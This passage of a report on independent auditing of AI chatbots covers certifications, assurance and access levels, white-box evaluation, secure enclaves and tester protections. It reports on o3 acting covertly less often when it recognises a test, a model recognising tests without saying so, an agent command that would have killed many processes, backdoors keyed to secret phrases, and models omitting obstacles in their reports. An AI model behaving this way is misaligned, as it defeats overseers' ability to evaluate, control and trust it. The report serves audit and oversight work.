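An AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agent that the company submitted. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. This is evidence about aIQ Capture, but not about KPMG's other AI tools. The tests were also spread across at least four kinds of problem, including false statements and attempts to feed the system malicious instructions. An equal split among four kinds would give each about 225 tests, which could well miss a failure that occurs once in 200 attempts.

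Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out further limits. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. Companies can meet some requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, although AIUC retests the agent every quarter. A buyer who sees a January certificate in October should therefore ask for the results of the latest retest.

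SOC 2 is an older type of examination, overseen by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accountant reports on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither tests what a chatbot says to its users. The examination can also leave out suppliers. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, states that the examination did not include the services of Amazon, which hosts METR's systems.

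In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai notes that it includes quarterly retesting. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The pairing improves on SOC 2 alone because it gives a business buyer evidence about the agent's behaviour as well as the company's general controls. But a parent should not read the result as a child-safety rating, because business risk differs from risk to a 15-year-old user. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon, since the AICPA is consulting on an update until January 15, 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

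### Turning the three claims into tests

The example company could hold all these certificates without anyone having checked its three claims. The 95% and one-hour figures are the company's own, so the auditor has to build the tests from the claims. The wording should be exact enough that two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same result.

For the crisis claim, the auditor has to define "clear" and "detects". A disclosure could count as clear when at least two of three clinicians, reading separately, agree that the user has expressed a wish to die or to hurt themselves. Detection could mean that the filter flags the conversation before the chatbot's next reply. The 95% must be a share of all clear disclosures, including those the filter missed. If the company studied only flagged conversations, it might find that 95% of them were real crises, but it wouldn't know how many disclosures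 the filter had missed.

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a clear disclosure, there are 10,000 such conversations a week, and a filter that exactly meets the claim misses 500 of them. The auditor should also report false alarms, even though the company made no promise about them, because a filter could catch every crisis by flagging everything. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the other conversations would give reviewers about 100,000 extra cases a week, making the one-hour claim very hard to meet.

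The auditor also needs a rule for sampling error before testing starts. If the filter catches 950 of 1,000 test disclosures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 96%. Since the company said "at least", a strict auditor would require the whole range to be at or above 95%, which would take about 964 catches.

The teen-mode claim includes no success rate, so a single 15-year-old in the adult version makes it false. It is also unclear whether "under-18s" means users who give an age under 18 or users who really are under 18. Parents will probably assume the latter. The auditor should ask the company to choose a rate it can defend and publish the revised claim. Suppose the company claims to place 90% of users who really are under 18 in teen mode by the end of their third conversation. If there are 200,000 such users, as many as 20,000 could remain in the adult version.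 Judging whether teen mode protects the teenagers in it requires separate child-safety criteria.

For the review claim, the auditor should measure the time from when the filter flags a conversation to when a trained person has read it and recorded a decision. The measurement has to include every flag, because nobody knows which ones are real crises until someone has looked. An average isn't enough, because it can obscure waits that are far too long. If reviewers reach 90% of flags in 20 minutes and the other 10% in four hours, the average is only 42 minutes. The auditor should also report nights and weekends separately, since delays are most likely then.

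| The company's claim | Testable criterion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot detects at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures | The filter flags at least 95% of all conversations in which two of three clinicians find a clear disclosure. It does so before the chatbot's next reply, and the whole margin of error is at or above 95%. |
| The chatbot places under-18s in a teen mode | At least 90% of users who really are under 18 are in teen mode by the end of their third conversation (revised claim). |
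| Staff review flagged crises within one hour | A trained person reads every flagged conversation and records a decision within 60 minutes of the flag, at any hour of the week. |

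## Deciding how much inside access a conclusion needs

The three criteria for the example chatbot need different evidence, so it makes sense for auditors to write down the intended conclusion first and then ask for the access it requires. Asking for everything costs more, exposes more secrets and can leave auditors with more material than they can read.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

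Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of non-public information that a company could share with an auditor. Some of it concerns the model itself. Unreleased versions, including copies saved at different points in training, let an auditor find a problem before launch and see when it first appeared. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. However, an early version may differ from the one customers get.

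Auditors can test a model with its safeguards switched off to see what would happen if those safeguards failed. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, it may not know how, or it may know but refuse to say. Testing the version without safeguards usually shows which is true. Reasoning traces also help, because the model sometimes writes that it could answer but shouldn't. They can also reveal a plan to mislead someone, although a model doesn't write down everything that affects its answer.

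Model internals include the model's parameters and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can build a detector, called a probe, for the activation pattern that accompanies a lie, then check whether that pattern also appears when the model gives answers that seem honest.

Training data shows what a model could have learned and whether it was trained on the questions in a safety test. Companies guard this data closely. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI a score of 0 on explaining how it acquired the data for two models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet and information from partners.

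Usage logs record what real people asked and how the product responded. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it's being observed, and logs of ordinary conversations come close to that. Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling everyday use doesn't help anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. Logs are the best evidence of how often a known failure occurs, but auditors looking for rare or new failures have to design tests for them.

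Incident records cover the failures a company already knows about, including near misses. IT Brief UK reports a near miss from OpenAI's internal use of a model. The model found many stuck processes and issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop in that part of the system. The command timed out, so no harm followed, and an outsider could not have known about it. OpenAI commented that "deployment reveals behaviors" that tests before release miss.

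Internal research includes the company's own safety tests. An auditor who can read the full results can check whether the company published only the good ones, and can rerun a sample. Evaluators often get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement takes little effort to provide and puts the company on record, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

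Decision records, such as release checklists, minutes and approval emails, show who knew about a problem and what they did. Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedure, and they are often the only source for things nobody wrote down. But interviews can be difficult to cite publicly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's current agreement with OpenAI, under which Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such terms, an auditor needs a record to back up almost every important interview.

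### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring more time and deeper access than the one below it. The training runs mentioned in the table are the long computations that produce or improve a model.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with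 novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months, at least | Grey-box access; safety documents; samples of training logs; incident information; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this product | About $1 million or more |
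| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major secret training runs; material misstatements | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools; compromised hardware suppliers | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
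| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams, on top of AAL-3 access | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

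At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather directly, and also check that the model they are examining is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. An auditor at either level can catch mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to catch a company that lies skilfully.

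AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat at every opportunity and would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and suggest that governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The authors describe their cost figures as very uncertain estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Beyond that, they leave the choice open because it depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. Spending $1 million to check the tone of a recipe assistant would be excessive, but that amount is small compared with the possible damage from a model that can break into a power company's network.

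### Levels reached by December 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could identify only a few pieces of work at AAL-1. As far as they knew, even the deepest outside pre-release assessments of models had relied on queries, some reasoning traces, versions without safeguards, limited documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and assessors standardised their methods.

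No published audit appears to have reached AAL-2 by December. The closest candidates are the assessments OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which place outside evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The evidence offered, including training data, monitoring records and conversations with engineers, resembles the AAL-2 list.

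But these projects have only just begun. They concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they will provide little information about subjects such as emotional dependence among users. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If the reports reproduce OpenAI's results and compare its procedures with its practice, they could reasonably count as AAL-2 for the areas they cover.

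AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable. Brundage and colleagues gave early and late 2027 as possible dates, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-3 looks optimistic because AAL-2 is still unproven.

### Access levels under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues tried to specify it for one kind of evaluation, testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They define three access levels based on access to the model, information about it and time to do the work.

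Charnock and colleagues consider Access Level 1 the minimum a company can offer under the Code, and suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. Evaluators can query the model, including a version without safety training, read its reasoning and turn off its filters. The company tells them which sensitive topics the training data covers and how well the filters perform, and summarizes its own test results.

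At Access Level 2, evaluators can also retrain the model on their own examples, see how likely it was to choose each word, and read a detailed account of the company's test methods. This level suits a model that is much more capable than the previous one. Access Level 3 adds the model's activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the company's full internal test reports. It suits cases where the release decision depends on the evaluators' results.

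The authors match their access levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading of the Code, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They think companies could offer Access Level 2 now.

Time may be the easiest part of access to check. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They could use existing tools to look for obvious faults, but had little chance to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

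Access levels describe what a company gives an evaluator, whereas assurance levels describe how far readers can trust the conclusion. Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. OpenAI's November pilot also includes Goodfire, a company that will analyse the inner workings of models, according to Mowshowitz. That is the kind of access found at Access Level 3. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. This may be very useful to OpenAI without giving a customer much independent assurance.

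The labels for levels of access are also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues treat reading a model's reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. "Black-box access" alone could mean an ordinary subscription or a special version of the model with every filter removed, so an audit report should list what the auditor could see and change.

### The case for looking inside the model

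Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat the main reasons. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, so the results depend heavily on their skill. Some faults are also almost impossible to find by asking questions. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when the input contains a secret phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase, but someone examining the model's activations might notice that part of the model responds to something unexpected.

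Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a newer reason, which is that some models behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo and OpenAI measured this effect in o3 by editing its reasoning. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

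Removing the passages from the model's reasoning and inserting them moved the results in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if the edits were just disturbing its behaviour in other ways. An evaluator who only questioned o3 could have seriously underestimated the problem.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic used probes and related tools on its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it had recognised a test without writing this down in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned it in writing in only 0.8%. The 6.5% figure relies on Anthropic's interpretation of the model's activations, so it is less certain than a count of written statements, but a monitor that read only the text would have missed those cases.

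Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should have whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. For instance, if Anthropic can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders should be able to run their tests with the same setting. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations and wrote the piece with AVERI, so both organisations have a stake in the conclusion. However, the piece's best evidence comes from experiments by or with the developers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

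There is less evidence on how much more outsiders would find with white-box access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model whose parameters were secret. The methods have succeeded on models that anyone can download. They should also work on secret models, but it would take a pilot to show whether they find enough to justify the extra risk.

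White-box access also leaves large gaps. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, and that outside tests have mostly not covered this. An auditor could study every parameter of a coding model and never learn that staff had given it permission to delete the company's backups.

Special access makes some questions harder to answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company notices a criminal who splits a harmful project among ten accounts. A test from an approved account with the usual limits removed would show little about how the company would treat a criminal, so the auditor would learn more by using ten ordinary subscriptions.

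### Cost, leaks and people

Besides paying audit fees, a company that grants deeper access needs its engineers to prepare special versions of the model, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this work, which should reduce confusion but won't free up the engineers. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, though auditors may spend the savings on more testing as models become more dangerous.

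Companies also have good reason to worry about leaks and misuse. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help commit a crime.

Honest evaluators can also create security risks. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, while the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. Charnock and colleagues think that secure facilities, restricted accounts and contracts can reduce the risks of deeper access enough to make it worthwhile. That seems plausible for Access Level 2, where the parameters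 can stay on the developer's servers. The case for Access Level 3 depends more on security arrangements that few people have tried.

Chiodo's complaint that a million documents are as useless as none is harder to answer with technology. He also told Krywko that an audit team needs matching expertise for each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Few assessors could staff a team like that for a large developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra information is of little use to evaluators who have only a few days to read it.

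One remedy is for the auditor to talk to staff first and use what they say to decide which documents to request. At the example company, the auditor could ask a reviewer to trace one flagged conversation from the first alarming message to the final decision. An hour of this would show which databases matter, and the auditor could then request only those records. The auditor should choose both the conversation and the reviewer, since a manager would naturally pick a case that went well.

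If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning that they should count the refusal against the company. Financial auditors already have rules for qualifying their opinion when a client withholds evidence. Without a rule like this, a company with bad records would do better to hide them than to show them.

### Evidence for the three claims

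An outsider can test part of the crisis claim by posing as a user in crisis and noting how often the chatbot offers a helpline or changes its tone. But the outsider can't see the flag, and invented messages may be more direct than real ones. For example, a real teenager might write only that her friends won't have to worry about her after Friday.

To find out how often the filter misses real disclosures, the auditor needs logs that include unflagged conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a clear disclosure, clinicians would have to read about a million random conversations to find 1,000 disclosures. With the filter's internal scores, they can instead read many of the conversations that fell just short of a flag and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the uneven sampling. The logs should also show whether anyone changed the filter's sensitivity.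 The auditor can use interviews to find out why they changed it, and whether reviewers know of a type of message that the filter regularly misses.

The teen-mode claim is unusual because the company's records can't show whether it is true. The logs show the age a user gave and when the system moved the account to teen mode. But if the system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the logs list that user as an adult. An outsider may get a better answer by recruiting teenagers who already use the chatbot, with their parents' permission, and checking which version each one has. If only 340 out of 400 (85%) were in teen mode, the claim of 90% would be in serious doubt.

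Logs are still useful for finding accounts that stayed in the adult version after the user gave an age under 18, or that left teen mode after the user entered a new birth date. Interviews would show how staff chose the threshold for treating someone as a teenager. They might have set it high because adults complained about being put in teen mode, which would leave more real teenagers in the adult version.

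To test the one-hour claim, an outsider can do little more than send an alarming message and see whether a reviewer gets in touch. An auditor needs the time of every flag and every decision, along with staff rotas. If the filter produces 110,000 flags a week and each takes three minutes to review, the company needs 5,500 hours of work a week, or nearly 140 full-time reviewers. An auditor who found only 30 would have reason to doubt the claim.

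Even perfect review times can mislead, because a tired reviewer might close 50 flags at once without reading them. The auditor should look for bursts of decisions a few seconds apart, then speak privately to people who work nights and weekends. Watching a shift would also help, although people tend to be more careful when an auditor is in the room.

For this, the auditor needs several months of records and interviews across departments, but not the model's parameters. That level of access is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. A full AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, or 50 cents for each of the chatbot's 2 million users, and auditing only these three claims should cost less. If the company will pay only for a few weeks of outside testing, the auditor can still report how the chatbot responded to test messages, but should list the one-hour claim as unverified.

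## Protecting trade secrets and users' data during an audit

The auditor of the example chatbot needs months of conversation logs, reviewers' records and interviews with staff. Both the company and its users have good reason to ask where that material might end up.

### What companies and users could lose

Losing control of the model's parameters, as Meta once did, would harm the company most. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

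Thieves can also get in through a company's partners. In August 2025, attackers stole a sales chatbot's log-in tokens and used them to copy large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. An audit firm with log-ins at five AI developers would be an attractive target. Even without a theft, its staff might carry one developer's methods to another.

Sharing information can also be illegal. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Companies may also fear that an auditor's notes will help someone sue them, for example by showing that managers ignored a warning.

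Users risk having strangers read things they have told nobody else. A 15-year-old who writes to a chatbot about self-harm probably doesn't expect a clinician from an audit firm to see it. If a tenth of the example chatbot's users are under 18 and they use it as much as adults do, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will include about 1,000 of theirs. The auditor can't simply leave them out, because the company has wrongly labelled some teenagers as adults.

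Privacy law allows this kind of sharing but restricts it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company needs a legal basis for sharing the logs and should share no more than the audit requires. The rules are stricter for health information, which most crisis conversations contain. In the United States, a company that passes on data about children under 13 must get written assurance that the recipient will keep it secure. That federal rule doesn't cover teenagers, so the audit contract has to provide more of their protection. It is safest to handle the whole sample as if every user were a child, limit who can read it, and set an early date for deleting it.

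The contract should also cover emergencies. A clinician may read a conversation from the previous evening in which a user is planning suicide that weekend. The clinician shouldn't know the user's name, so someone at the company has to be on call to identify the user and respond.

### The RUSI Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a task force to work out which kinds of access create which risks. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with a total of 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies. Participants and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

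The rows of the resulting matrix are eight kinds of access, from asking a model questions to changing its parameters. The columns are seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen log-ins, plus "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real-world harm. Most cells describe how one kind of access could lead to one kind of harm and rate the connection high, medium or low. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it, while a low rating means the access contributes only indirectly. The ratings therefore don't estimate how likely a leak is, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative.

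The matrix rates the risk of accidental exposure as low for an auditor who only sends the chatbot messages and reads its answers. The auditor might discover a phrasing that the crisis filter always misses, save it in a shared folder and forget to make the folder private. That would be embarrassing, but the company could fix the filter. The recommended precautions include security training, software that detects leaks and an agreement to report incidents. The matrix rates the risk of bypassing safeguards as high for the same access, because people find such phrasings by asking the chatbot questions.

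The matrix rates the risk of model theft as high when an auditor can read the model's internals. The auditor may be able to copy the parameters, and the company can't recall a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer, explained below), systems that block exports, security screening, logs of each session and contracts that require the auditor to destroy data afterwards. The technical measures matter most, because a contract mainly lets the company sue after a theft. Hurel and colleagues also recommend log-ins that expire automatically for every kind of access.

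The matrix has no row for users' conversations, which is a serious gap for the example audit. Under the matrix's definitions, access to raw logs would probably rate high for accidental exposure, because an auditor can leak conversations only if it has received them.

### Ways to share sensitive material

An audit usually starts with a non-disclosure agreement, which sets out what the auditor may see, how to store it, when to delete it and the penalty for a leak. The agreement should also settle what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team. They also point to "clean teams" in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could bar people who have read one developer's training methods from auditing that developer's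 rivals for a year. These measures protect the company, but the auditor still has to trust that the company has handed over everything relevant.

When documents are too sensitive to leave the company's premises, the auditor can read them there on a company computer and take away only approved notes. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use in such cases, including escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file opened. The auditor has to trust that nobody removed or edited files beforehand. The company can also see from the record what the auditor is looking for, which gives managers time to prepare their answers. An auditor can reduce both problems by asking for a full index and choosing some files at random.

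The auditor can answer many questions without seeing individual records. To test the example company's one-hour claim, the auditor could write a short program that measures the time between each flag and the reviewer's decision. The company supplies a fake database with the same columns as the real one, so the auditor can check that the program works. Company engineers then confirm that the program doesn't extract names or messages, run it on the real database and return a table of waiting times for each hour of the week. The table should merge very small groups, since a row describing one user could reveal that user's identity.

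In this arrangement, the auditor trusts the company to run the program unchanged on the complete database. One way to check is to send 20 alarming test messages at times the company doesn't know, from accounts it can't recognise, and have the program report how many flags came in during each minute when a test message was sent. If a flag is missing, the company has to explain why.

Clinicians have to read real conversations to judge whether the filter misses crises. The company can first replace names, addresses and schools with neutral labels, but people can still be identified from the rest of what they write. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches. A teenager who describes her family, her illness and the only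 swimming club in a small town could be identified the same way.

Removing identifying details from users' conversations can damage the evidence. If the software deletes "Friday" from a message saying that the user's friends won't have to worry any more after Friday, a clinician may miss the warning. The auditor has to trust that the software removed only identifying details. To keep the company from picking the easiest conversations, the auditor can choose a random sample itself from a list of conversation numbers.

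Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, an AI model could read every internal incident report, count those involving teenagers and summarise what went wrong for the auditor. The auditor then has to trust the model to include everything important, and trust whoever wrote its instructions. This requires a lot of trust if the company uses its own model, especially as OpenAI has reported that its latest models sometimes omit known obstacles when describing their work. The auditor should write the instructions and compare some summaries with the originals in the reading room. If 5% of the summaries leave out something serious, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

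### Secure enclaves and attested tests

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip, so even the computer's owner can't read it. A company can put its model into an enclave and an auditor can put in its test questions without either seeing the other's material.

Both sides need to know what software is running inside before they send anything. The chip can tell them through a process called attestation:

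1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
2. As software loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it, called a hash. Changing a single character of the software would change the hash.
3. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The number shows that the report is new.
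4. The auditor and the company each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public, they can rebuild the software and calculate the hashes themselves.
5. If everything matches, they send in the encrypted model and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The enclave also has to hash the model, the test program and the questions to show that the stated test ran on the stated model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that signs these hashes together with the result and publishes them in a public log. A regulator could later confirm which model received the score without seeing its parameters.

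Attestation doesn't show that the test questions were good, or that customers use the model that was tested. The company could submit a well-behaved version and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public product in an enclave too, so that each reply comes with proof that the audited model produced it. For the example chatbot, the proof would also have to cover the filter settings and hidden instructions.

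Large developers don't yet routinely offer customers this kind of proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's enclave technology through their standard programming interfaces. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring enclaves into everyday use, but calls the gap between demonstrations and working products "substantial".

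### What the first trials cost

The most realistic trial so far is a "double-blind" evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested the model with unused questions from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, on subjects such as weapons, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Both tests used software made by the non-profit OpenMined. According to its article *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried the same approach in 2024, but they used only public material, so no secrets were at risk.

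The Gemini trial still required a good deal of trust in Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud computer, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. A future trial would be more convincing on another company's cloud.

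Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and didn't measure it in the trial. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 1–3% with well-chosen settings and by 30–40% with poor ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and the company's name suggests it may benefit from low figures. They didn't test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

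Running a model in an enclave slows it more when auditors look inside it than when they only ask it questions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made the model about 7% slower in normal use and 33% slower with tools that record its activations. These tools make the main processor send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and the machine has to encrypt each exchange. With the tools, a ten-hour test would take a little over 13 hours, which is a weak reason to skip it. The figures come from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves.

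Costs have fallen considerably since Schnabl and colleagues built their 2025 prototype, which couldn't use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 for an unprotected model on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. Trask and colleagues now think the main obstacle is the staff time needed for legal agreements and code reviews.

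*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that current enclaves typically can't handle the very largest models in practice and offer limited protection against skilled attackers who can physically reach the machine. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, but producing the proof has historically taken many thousands of times longer than running the model.

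Enclaves could protect users' conversations as well as models. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). An auditor could similarly run its own crisis detector on a week of chatbot logs inside an enclave and receive only the totals. Clinicians would still have to read a sample of the conversations to find out how often the detector was wrong, but far fewer people would see users' messages.

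### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Unlike an invited auditor, a consumer rater usually doesn't have the company's permission to test its product. A researcher who claims to be 13 to see how a chatbot responds is probably breaking the company's terms of service. The company could close her account, sue her or accuse her of computer misuse. Midjourney suspended the film artist Reid Southen after he published near-copies of film scenes that its image generator had produced.

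A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own rules, not to punish testers who meet certain conditions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because losing an account can end a study even without a lawsuit.

Existing protection for researchers is patchy and mostly concerns security. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-misuse law. But companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research into problems like bad dieting advice, which may not count as security flaws. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, gives vetted cybersecurity researchers models with fewer restrictions. Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't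 cover other kinds of testing, so it wouldn't help someone studying how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they could also shield careless auditors. If an auditor copied 5,000 teenagers' conversations onto an unencrypted laptop and left it on a train, a law that protected everything done in good faith might leave the families with nobody to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours to protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and to leave no gap in liability.

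A sensible safe harbour would stop the company from punishing testers for the test itself but leave users free to seek compensation for any harm the testers caused them. To qualify, testers would have to collect as little personal data as possible, store it securely and report dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them. An independent body should decide whether a tester has met these conditions, because a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could otherwise claim that almost any test had broken them.

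## Testing the product from outside

A tester can learn a lot about the example chatbot without the company's help by using it as a customer would. An invited auditor should run the same tests, because they cover the finished product with its filters and hidden instructions in place.

### Running the conversations

Testers should open or buy ordinary accounts in the chatbot's own app. Many developers also sell access to their models through an API, a connection for other companies' software. Automated tests are easier to run through an API, but it may not use the same model as the app. For *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documents of nine AI developers, seven of which run both an API and a chatbot. None of the seven disclosed exactly which version of the model its chatbot was using.

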